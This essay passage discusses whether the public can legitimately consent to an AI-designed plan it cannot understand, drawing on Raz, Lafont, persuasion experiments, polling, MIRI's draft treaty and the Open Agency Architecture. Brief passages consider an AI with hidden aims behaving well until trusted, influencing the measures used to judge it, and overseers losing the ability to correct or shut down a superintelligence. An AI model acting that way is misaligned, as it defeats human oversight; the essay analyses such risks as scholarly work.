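Some people think the public could approve a plan it does not understand, in which case a planner would not have to appeal to an emergency to justify it. Patients agree to operations they could not describe, litigants accept rulings they cannot follow, and voters leave interest rates to central bankers. On this view, people need to know whom they are trusting, on what terms and at what risk, but not how the plan works.

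Someone who holds this view can accept Seth Lazar's publicity requirement, under which citizens must be able to tell whether power over them is legitimate. They only deny that citizens have to understand a plan to be able to tell.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of why it can make sense to obey someone whose reasoning one does not know. He called it the service conception of authority, because an authority has the right to rule only if its rule serves the people it commands. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

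- People do better at what they already have reason to do by following the authority than by working things out themselves. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.
- Getting the matter right is more important than people deciding it for themselves.
- The authority bases its commands on reasons that already apply to those people.

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, describes a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Members want the club to run well, and the board can judge better than they can what that requires, so the ban replaces the members' own reasons. A member who thinks one small slide would do no harm should not weigh that thought against the ban, because the board has already considered reasons of that kind.

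Everyone has reason to avoid extinction, so an AI system that was much better than people at avoiding it would seem to satisfy the normal justification thesis easily. Raz's condition about deciding for oneself is harder to meet. Few people would insist on making their own mistakes about whether humanity survives, but many would insist on a say in what sort of world comes afterwards. A plan that only stopped dangerous AI might therefore meet the condition, while one that also rearranged the world's governments probably would not. A plan that people didn't understand could turn out to be either kind.

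Raz also gives limited help to people who care about authorisation. As Kirby explains, Raz thought consent could make the difference only in marginal cases, where a regime falls just short of the other conditions. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test does not capture what makes a democracy legitimate, partly because a rational and expert dictator could pass it. Estlund's point that knowing best does not make anyone the boss is similar. So people who think the public can authorise an opaque plan can use Raz's point about understanding, but they need a separate argument that the public's free choice makes the plan legitimate.

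Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), added that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects", since people who cannot reliably tell which authorities deserve obedience will follow the right one only by luck. He thought that people who defer remain self-reliant because they use their own judgement to decide whom to follow. How carefully they should investigate that choice depends on how much is at stake. If everyone's life depends on a plan, they should investigate about as thoroughly as anyone could. But they can't examine the plan itself, only the planner's record and the terms on offer.

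Placani doubts that people can meet this requirement even in ordinary cases. Showing people that they would do better to obey gives them a reason to act as if the authority were legitimate, not a reason to believe that it is. People can also have reason to believe something without having reason to act on it. In an example Placani cites from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone believes that a very tall ladder is stable but won't rely on it before checking, because so much depends on it. A voter could likewise believe an AI's forecast and still reasonably refuse to stake everyone's life on it.

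### The terms on which people delegate

Democracies already give a lot of power to people nobody elected. Rost examines several such arrangements to see what makes them tolerable. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than the legislators who oversee them. But legislators give the bank a mandate, such as keeping inflation low, and everyone can see whether prices are rising. The bank publishes its minutes, its officials testify, and politicians choose who succeeds those officials. These safeguards can make up for each other, so even if a bank's reasoning is obscure, its officials still have to answer awkward questions and politicians may appoint a new governor.

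Courts have had a harder time with software. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and whose developer treats its workings as a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limitations and said that a score could not determine a sentence. Rost considers this a partial failure, because the court could not make the company disclose anything. But researchers later found that the program did no better than untrained volunteers. They could test it without seeing the code by comparing its predictions with what the defendants went on to do.

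Rost's example of emergency power is the Roman dictator. The Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months to preserve the constitution, but not to change it. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. The arrangement relied on the dictator being one Roman among many, who would suffer if he overstayed his term. It eventually broke down, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

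Delegation is acceptable in these cases because it comes with a mandate, a track record, monitoring, and the power to revoke it. The overseers do not need to be able to do the job themselves, but they must be able to recognise when someone is doing it badly.

An opaque plan could have a mandate. A legislature might instruct an AI system to end the acute risk period without killing anyone or changing any country's constitution. Monitoring would be poor, since nobody would know what to watch for. The legislature could not revoke the mandate after launch unless the planner divided the plan into stages and stopped for a new vote after each one. Stages would be a real improvement, but they would also give rivals time to react, and a planner who wanted an opaque plan for its speed might not accept them.

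### Consent as a waiver

People who hold this position most often cite medicine, but doctors no longer rely on trust alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how informed consent replaced the assumption that "doctor knows best" during the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, called the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" in medical research.

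It is less clear how much a patient has to know. Manson and O'Neill argued in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that consent can never be fully specific, since any description of an operation leaves something out, and that more detail is not always ethically better. They treat consent as waiving a particular protection, such as the right not to be cut open or drugged, for a particular purpose. A patient who agrees to have her appendix out allows a surgical team to open her abdomen for that operation, but not to take a kidney. She needs to know what she is waiving and what might go wrong, but not how the surgeon ties off an artery.

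General anaesthesia is probably the best example in support of this argument. Doctors have used it since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about exactly how it makes people unconscious. Patients know that it wears off, that it very occasionally kills someone, and that an anaesthetist will be watching. Hardly anyone thinks their consent is invalid, so people can sometimes consent to something nobody fully understands.

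If consent to a plan works in the same way, the public would have to understand four things about it:

- **Limits:** what the plan may affect, what it must leave alone, and when it ends.
- **Stakes:** how likely it is to fail, who would suffer if it did, and what will probably happen if nobody carries it out.
- **Who can stop it:** which people have that power, and until what point.
- **What nobody could undo:** for example deaths, or a permanent change in who controls the world's computers.

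A voter could grasp all this in an afternoon without seeing the design. But somebody has to know the answers first. A surgeon knows that removing an appendix does not affect the kidneys, whereas nobody knows the full consequences of an opaque plan, so officials filling in the list could only copy what the planner told them.

The waiver model therefore suits plans whose workings people do not understand but whose boundaries they can enforce from outside. Suppose an AI system designs a circuit that stops a chip from taking part in very large training runs, and no engineer can work out why it is so hard to bypass. Engineers would still know where the circuit was, and they could test it on a thousand chips or leave it out of the next generation. The public could approve that plan much as patients approve an anaesthetic. The plan would be much less opaque than a list of devices and software whose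 combined effect nobody understands.

### Whose protections, and who may ask

A patient who consents to treatment waives only her own protections, but a majority that approves a plan also waives the protections of the people who voted against it. Majorities can tax people who object, but most democracies have some protections that a majority can't remove, and no electorate may vote to kill one person for the sake of another's health. It isn't obvious that an election could authorise a plan that might kill a large number of people.

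Requiring everyone to agree would be no better, because urgent goals could then depend on "the whims of a capricious few", a worry described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority. According to functionalist theories of authority, some goals are so important that a state may pursue them whether or not its subjects agree. That might justify a plan to prevent extinction by putting safety first, much as Mittiga's theory does, but it would not show that anyone had authorised the plan.

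Whether silence counts as consent also depends on who asks. In a well-known example, the chairman of a board proposes something and invites objections, and everyone's silence counts as agreement. In the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer's version, a window washer swings in and makes the same proposal. The board's silence no longer counts as agreement, because the window washer has no authority to ask. A company that published an opaque design and took the lack of protest as permission would also lack that authority.

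One reply, from the encyclopedia, is that where no authority exists yet, perhaps anyone may propose something, as long as people can object without fear. The world has no government, so a company might say that it has as much right to propose a plan as anyone else. This seems fair, but the company would have to give up the plan if enough people objected, which makes its proposal quite unlike a pivotal act.

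### When the overseers cannot keep up

Rost asks what happens to delegation when the delegate is a superintelligence, and deliberately chooses a favourable case. The system has a narrow constitutional role, such as watching for existential risks or checking that countries comply with treaties. People can override or dissolve it and must renew its mandate regularly, and it at least tries to do its job. Rost applies six tests to this system, comparing it with an existing institution in each.

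| Test | What it asks | Existing case | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it meet a defensible standard for rightful authority, such as public reason? | COMPAS | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others question it and impose penalties? | Central banks | Weak, though technical progress could help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Unsolved, though technical progress could help |
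| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design could help |
| Resilience | Can everything else carry on if it breaks? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design could help |

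The system fails on subsidiarity because it would be better than parliaments at nearly everything, so they would keep handing it more work, and each transfer would look sensible. Courts could enforce written limits on what parliaments hand over. The system also fails on resilience because so much would depend on it alone, though several systems that checked each other might fix that.

Rost thinks no such repair is available for legitimacy and non-domination. Rawls's idea of public reason assumes that citizens can follow the reasons they hear, so better tools might reveal how a system reached its decision, but that won't help if the reasoning is beyond human minds. Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination assumes that people can contest what the powerful do. People usually deal with an overbearing official by strengthening oversight or finding a replacement, but neither helps when the domination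 comes from the gap in ability itself. Both theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, which has always been true until now. Rost concludes that the theories need extending, and that nobody has yet worked out how.

The safeguards also stop compensating for each other. Following the system's reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate it, so if they lose that ability, they lose all three safeguards at once. This is a serious problem for the comparison with central banks, because a central bank that is hard to understand is tolerable mainly when its other safeguards still work.

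Rost considers the objection that the result is rigged, since the tests come from democratic theory and the system is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but it won't persuade someone who thinks good outcomes are enough to justify power. Rost also discusses a permanent institution, whereas an opaque plan might run once and then end. A plan that left nobody in charge would dominate people less, but nobody could decline to renew it. Rost's suggestion that such systems should work only where people can judge the outcomes would also exclude most plans of this kind.

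### Lafont on blind deference

Permission might not be enough even if people gave it freely. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues this in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) about proposals to let experts or randomly chosen citizens make political decisions for everyone else. She objects to "politically blind" deference, in which people have no reason to expect the decisions to match what they would have decided themselves with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin is deferring blindly in this sense. Lafont does not object to technical ignorance, because people can know nothing about a subject and still have reason to think that whoever decides it shares their aims.

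In Lafont's view, people who defer to someone they think is more likely to be right are still deferring blindly, because the right answer might conflict with their own interests and values. Being able to revoke permission doesn't change this. She compares it to citizens authorising a dictator to make every political decision. They would not be living in a democracy merely because they could change their minds later.

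Lafont writes, "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own." She gives the example of a majority that favours allowing gene editing of human embryos. Someone might accept this view because the majority is probably right, without knowing whether it is right because the technique is harmless, because the benefits outweigh the risks, or because utilitarianism is true. Each reason would have different consequences for the rest of their beliefs.

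In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), Lafont applies this to experts. During the pandemic, doctors and economists could explain the choices, but citizens had to decide which economic risks were worth taking to save lives. Central bankers may set interest rates only to pursue goals that citizens have already chosen. *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* answers that deferring to technical experts is not blind, since people can give reasons for it. It mentions climate engineering as a subject where citizens need expert knowledge. Lafont would agree about the technical questions, but cooling the planet might move rainfall from one country to another, and expertise can't settle which country should have the drought.

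The same division applies to an opaque plan. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, so leaving survival to an AI system would not be politically blind. But letting the system decide who gains power and who bears the burdens would be politically blind, unless people had some reason to think that it shared their values.

Lafont's standard is fairly undemanding, since any reason will do, even a mistaken one. People could look for such a reason by testing the system on decisions they can judge. So her objection excludes fewer opaque plans than it seems to. The harder problem is that people's values differ. Lafont argues that when a randomly chosen panel of citizens splits, outsiders have no more reason to trust its majority than its minority. An AI system that chose between the values of eight billion people would put many of them in the same position.

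### An act without a track record

People who authorise a plan without understanding it have to rely on the planner's record, but a single irreversible act has no record. If the system has given good advice 300 times without a mistake, its error rate is probably below about 1%, but only for similar decisions, and rearranging the world to prevent extinction is unlike any of them. A system with hidden aims would also have strong reason to behave well before being given that task.

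Rost identifies another problem with applying Raz here. To judge an authority by its results, people have to compare those results with what would have happened without it. A plan that changed the whole world would leave nothing to compare it with, and a very capable system could influence the measures people used to judge it.

Surgeons have faced a smaller version of this problem. Before performing the first human heart transplant, in Cape Town in 1967, Christiaan Barnard reportedly told the patient, Louis Washkansky, and his wife that it had an 80% chance of success. Surgeons had practised on dogs, but they had no record of human transplants to support that figure. Washkansky lived for eighteen days. He was dying anyway and might well have agreed if Barnard had admitted that nobody knew the odds. That admission would have been a better basis for consent, and a planner could be just as open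 about not knowing the odds.

When a drug has no track record in humans, researchers first test it on a few people. In 2006, researchers in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers in quick succession. All six suffered organ failure, although animal tests had given no warning. They survived, and an expert inquiry recommended giving new drugs of this kind to one person at a time. People can consent to unknown risks on those terms, because the trial stops if someone is badly harmed. An opaque plan that works all at once would expose everyone to its risks from the start.

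### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Mathematics seems to offer a way to trust a result without understanding it or relying on a track record. In 2026 AI systems solved several long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science, and supplied proofs that Lean, a program for checking mathematics, could verify. Lean tests every step against a small set of logical rules, so even an AI that wanted to deceive everyone would have to produce a valid proof. Anyone can run the check again, and a rejected proof does no harm. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people had assurance of the results before they understood them.

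Even here, people have to read the theorem. If it states only that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order, a program that discards its input and returns an empty list would satisfy it.

A computer can't check a plan for world affairs the way it checks a mathematical proof, partly because nobody can state the plan's goal as a theorem. People trying to define "humanity survives and remains free" mathematically would disagree about what freedom means. A proof would also need premises about how generals, voters and markets behave. A computer can check what follows from those premises but not whether they are true, and a false premise would let the planner prove almost anything.

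Checkers could still help with parts of a plan. In 2009 researchers in Australia published a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. The proof assumed that the hardware behaved as expected. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a family of attacks that steal secrets by exploiting the way processors run instructions before establishing that they are needed, which shows that such an assumption can hide serious flaws. A proof that a plan's software would never touch a hospital network would be useful, and voters could understand what it guaranteed. But it would not show whether the plan as a whole would lead to a decent world.

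### Explanations written by the planner

Hardly anyone could examine the design of an opaque plan, so the public would probably learn about the plan from the system that made it. An AI system can answer each person's questions patiently and in any language, but it may also be very good at persuading them to agree.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a position on a political issue. The experiments covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up a month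 after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to pack the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Under that instruction, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. The team also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve replies would change someone's mind most, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model.

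The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The models may have made more mistakes because they included more claims, so this doesn't show that falsehoods persuade better than truths. Nobody had told the models to lie, but selecting for agreement, or asking for as many facts as possible, was enough to make their claims less reliable.

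These were paid volunteers discussing issues that most of them would not have to act on. Later work suggests that the effects go beyond opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models that concealed their persuasive aim had sizable effects on whether people signed real British petitions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots were more persuasive than human advocates, though the humans appeared only in videos of up to a minute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can now be more persuasive than experts too. A system able to plan the end of the acute risk period would presumably be more persuasive still.

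A planner seeking approval would have much the same incentive as the system that picked the most persuasive reply. Its explanation of an opaque plan would have to leave out most of what made the plan work, and no human could check whether the rest was a fair summary. People might still feel that they understood the plan. Manson and O'Neill's approach to consent stresses honest and accurate communication, and a vote won by such an explanation would fall short of that even if every voter was delighted with the plan. The public would see the plan as highly legitimate, but the vote would do very little to authorise it.

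One remedy is to have somebody other than the planner explain the plan, and to give its opponents an equally capable AI. Hackenburg's participants heard only one side, and in a real campaign the persuasive effects of the two sides might partly cancel out. Opponents would still struggle to find a flaw in a design that nobody could follow. They would have more success challenging the plan's limits, its stakes, who could stop it and what nobody could undo. For example, they could ask for a demonstration that the off switch works without understanding the rest of the design.

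## Understandable plans already proposed, and how much consent they have

People have already written several plans that others can explain, while the opaque plan is still a thought experiment. The understandable plans include a call for a ban, signed by tens of thousands of people; MIRI's draft treaty; a design for AI systems with mathematical guarantees; and the slowdowns that AI companies have begun to announce. These plans differ a lot in who can follow them, whose consent their backers have sought, and what the backers admit they would give up.

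### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which MIRI's researchers quoted in support of their treaty. The statement is a single sentence that almost anybody can follow. It calls for a ban on superintelligence that would be lifted only with broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in."

The signatories are an unusually mixed group. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures soon after the launch (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). The statement's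 page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Rost's count is over 133,000.

Signatures count only people who cared enough to sign, so the Future of Life Institute also published a poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Campaigners usually quote two of its findings. The poll found that 64% of American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

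The polling firm's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers 2,000 adults surveyed online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. It gives this question only as a heading, "Opinion on how advanced AI should be developed", but the answers are fairly clear.

| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
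| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | about 34% |
| Ambiguous (the firm's label) | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

(The two approximate shares are differences between published totals, and the remaining 4% or so fit none of these groups.) Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone outside the last row as an opponent, even people content with normal business and people with no clear view. A fairer summary is that opponents of development under present conditions outnumbered supporters by four to one, which is still a large majority.

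### How much the respondents understood

Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. The description mentioned inventing new technologies and outmanoeuvring human organisations. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits, critics warned of extreme risks, and many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only weeks or months. This is a reasonable briefing for a survey, but it takes about a minute to read.

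Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew by asking which of 16 things AI could already do. About a quarter got at least 12 right, and 15% got seven or fewer. Just under half answered correctly about whether AI can deceive people, and fewer did about whether it can act to avoid being shut down. Among high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed until it was safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. So the majority is not mainly people who know nothing about AI.

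One weakness of the test is that people learn about deception and resistance to shutdown from warnings about AI, so anyone who had read the warnings would both score better and worry more. People who rated their knowledge as advanced or expert were more common among supporters of rapid development than in the population as a whole. Some answers were also inconsistent. Among people who work in AI, slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

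Newer polls had similar results. In another Bryson Gillette survey, of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). In a separate poll, half of voters thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

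These polls are good evidence that most Americans share the statement's aim, but not that they consent to any particular way of achieving it. Nobody told the respondents that a ban might need foreign inspectors in American data centres or limits on what scientists may study. The respondents were also all American, although an effective ban would bind everyone.

### What the statement leaves out

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected to the statement on these grounds. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Ball thought that a ban without global coordination would fail as soon as somebody could build a superintelligence, and that the coordination needed to enforce one would be alarming in itself. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child"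 or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to implement.

Both have a point. A campaign may start with an aim and work out the means later, and a short sentence that Bannon and Rice can both sign helps show politicians that the worry crosses party lines. But the statement is easy to understand partly because it leaves out what people would argue about. Even its signatories describe it differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said it was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures, though the statement uses the word "prohibition".

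The statement also says little about what people would give up under a ban. Many signatories argue that specialised AI tools could deliver the benefits without superintelligence. The public was less sure. In the institute's own survey, 67% of respondents thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 58% said the same of ending disease, ageing and death.

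The statement makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the ban but doesn't call for a vote before imposing it. Imposing it without a vote is defensible if the ban mostly stops some people from endangering the rest. But nobody has specified how strong the support must be, in which countries, or who would measure it. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met such a condition. The Austrian public used a veto of this kind in 1978, when it voted by about 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a completed nuclear power station, which never opened.

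Companies can also try to create public support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, remembered hearing things at OpenAI like "We need to sell the public on AGI". The reasoning he recalled was that people would otherwise be angry and would not let the company build it.

### Asking people who have had time to think

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls give better evidence of considered opinion. Organisers choose ordinary people more or less at random, give them briefings and experts to question, and record their views after they have discussed the issue. So far, few of these exercises have covered superintelligence.

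According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated in October 2025 on a Colorado law about algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. Their conclusions therefore have little bearing on a halt. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland who agreed on 20 proposals about AI in November 2025. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that Britain set up a standing assembly on AI and society.

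*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposed a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to help set the pace of AI development. If such an assembly spent several weekends on MIRI's draft treaty, including the parts about force, we would learn far more about consent from its verdict than from another survey. People who did not attend would still not have consented, as Lafont would point out, but they could read the assembly's reasons and see what people like themselves had found troubling.

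### The price of MIRI's treaty

MIRI's draft treaty supplies the details that Ball found missing, and Scher and colleagues present it as an example of how the statement's prohibition could work in practice. Besides limiting chips and training runs, the treaty restricts research, which would probably surprise the statement's supporters most.

The reason for it is that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year, according to the estimates that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations, the largest the treaty permits, would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 3⁴ = 81 times as much computation. That is about eight times the 10²⁵ mark that GPT-4 was among the first to pass. In about two and a half years, a single chip would do the work that now takes sixteen, so the rule against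 unmonitored clusters of more than 16 chips would soon have little effect. Eventually ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and monitoring those would be far more intrusive than monitoring data centres.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, seems to have cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven on its own. So the treaty would forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Perhaps at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. States would monitor them through intelligence gathering, interviews and protection for whistleblowers, and inspectors would confirm that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

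Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about it. They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would lose money. They compare these drawbacks with at least a 10% chance of extinction, which is roughly what many experts estimate and far more risk than regulators accept from nuclear power. The comparison is fair, but it depends on how much of the 10% the treaty would remove, and they concede that the treaty could fail through secret state projects or countries that stay outside it.

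The treaty relies on detection to deal with secret violations. For open violations, members could add export controls and visa bans to the sanctions that would come before any use of force. The treaty has to reach everyone because a partial halt does not last. According to the paper, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if America paused alone, and somebody else might catch up in a couple of years if only America and China paused.

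The treaty does better on clarity than on consent. No government has adopted it, so nobody has authorised it yet. If the United States and China adopted it, American voters could vote against the politicians who signed it, but Chinese citizens could not. Most other countries would join because the two superpowers wanted them to, and reluctant ones could face sanctions. Scher and colleagues limit the number of parties in charge so that they can respond quickly, which gives smaller countries less say. Their suggested conditions for lifting the halt include a long record of successful safety research, agreement that the methods work, and controls on misuse, but not public approval, although the statement they quote requires it.

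People can support the treaty for different reasons, an advantage Rawls would have recognised. A halt would also slow mass unemployment, new weapons and the concentration of power, which can worry even people who doubt that AI will rebel. A plan supported only by an AI's forecast gives people one reason to accept it.

It matters that this plan came from MIRI, because MIRI's own founder made the case for acting first in *AGI Ruin*, yet its staff now propose a treaty that governments would debate, sign and enforce. The AI Futures Project, which also expects dangerous AI soon, has made a similar choice. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the project's researcher Eli Lifland says he wants companies to pause AI research as soon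 as possible while governments negotiate an international deal, and he cites MIRI's treaty as one example.

These people mostly choose a treaty because they don't trust any AI that could produce a better plan, so their choice doesn't show that they value consent above survival. But they also believe catastrophe is close and see that as a reason to halt sooner, which shows that the belief doesn't commit anyone to an opaque plan.

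### The Open Agency Architecture

At the end of 2022, the researcher David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, proposed something more ambitious in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. His goal was an AI system that could help end the acute risk period ethically, without creating new catastrophic risks. People would not have to trust the AI's reasoning, because they would fix in advance what it had to achieve and what it had to avoid.

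The process has roughly four steps:

1. Scientists, with help from AI, build a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world. A group of humans must understand it between them, as scientists between them understand existing science.
2. The people with a stake in the outcome say what they care about, and a bargaining procedure combines their answers.
3. An AI searches for a course of action that scores well inside the model, and a computer verifies that it stays within the agreed limits there.
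4. The stakeholders receive reports on the result, review it and vote before anyone deploys it.

Turan, Collins and colleagues wrote a roadmap for building this gradually. In their simplest version, the "world model" is a council of experts who write down what they think would happen under each policy. Later, language models would translate those predictions into mathematics and propose ways to fill the gaps. The roadmap starts with modest uses, such as dividing a city budget or running an electricity grid.

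For the bargaining step they favour a method named after the mathematician John Nash, which selects the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get if talks failed. In their version, if talks fail, a lottery picks one party at random to get its way. Suppose two countries each rate their own favourite plan 10 and the other's favourite 0. The lottery is worth 5 to each of them. A compromise that they rate 7 and 6 gives gains of 2 and 1, with a product of 2. Another that they rate 8 and 5.2 has a higher total rating, but its gains are 3 and 0.2, with a product of 0.6. Nash's method picks the first, because a very small gain for one party counts heavily against an option.

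This is a serious attempt to make consent part of the design. However, the result depends on who counts as a party. Denmark has as much weight in the lottery as China if each country is a party, whereas it has very little if each person is. We can't determine mathematically which is fair. Values are also hard to turn into numbers. The roadmap suggests measuring fairness with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. That might suit a city budget, but it doesn't measure who controls the machinery that prevents dangerous AI.

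Most people would also have to take the model on trust. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Gabin Kolly write in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* that the architecture takes extensive knowledge to understand fully, and that there were too few public explanations of it. Experts would understand the model, though perhaps each only a part of it, and everyone else would get reports and a vote. This is much better than an opaque plan, because people who disagreed with each other could examine every piece and object in public. It also resembles patients' consent, since the public would know the limits without following the method. But the guarantees cover only what the model includes, and voters could not tell from a report what the modellers forgot.

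Turan and colleagues admit that all this formal work might slow AI development, which they call an "alignment tax". If every major laboratory slowed down, they think the delay would be welcome because it would leave more time for safety. If only some did, others might take a riskier path and finish first. So the architecture needs something like a halt to protect it while people build it, but it can't provide one.

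In March 2024 davidad stopped using the old name as a title and added a note that the draft proposal was largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* also refers readers to the programme's thesis for the current version. The government-funded agency set aside £59 million for the programme and aimed it at particular systems such as energy networks, where engineers can write down fairly precisely what counts as safe. That is a sensible place to begin, but an electricity grid does not need a worldwide vote, so this work does little to test the proposal's bargaining and voting.

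### Slowdowns led by AI companies

Companies can act without a treaty or a model of the world. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because of the good AI could do. But Amodei thought the most dangerous stretch called for a slower pace. He announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Parekh (2026),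 in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, noted that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

Anyone can understand a 14-day wait, but its effect is harder to see, and forecasters think it is small. Lifland reported that in the AI Futures Project's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects this estimate is slightly low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic continues it, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

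Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and estimated that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the longer by 126. They explain that research slows only a little because it continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Both estimates come from the same project's modelling, so they do not confirm each other, but both are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued could greatly reduce the danger.

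Häggström (2026) harshly criticized Amodei's second essay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. He now wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

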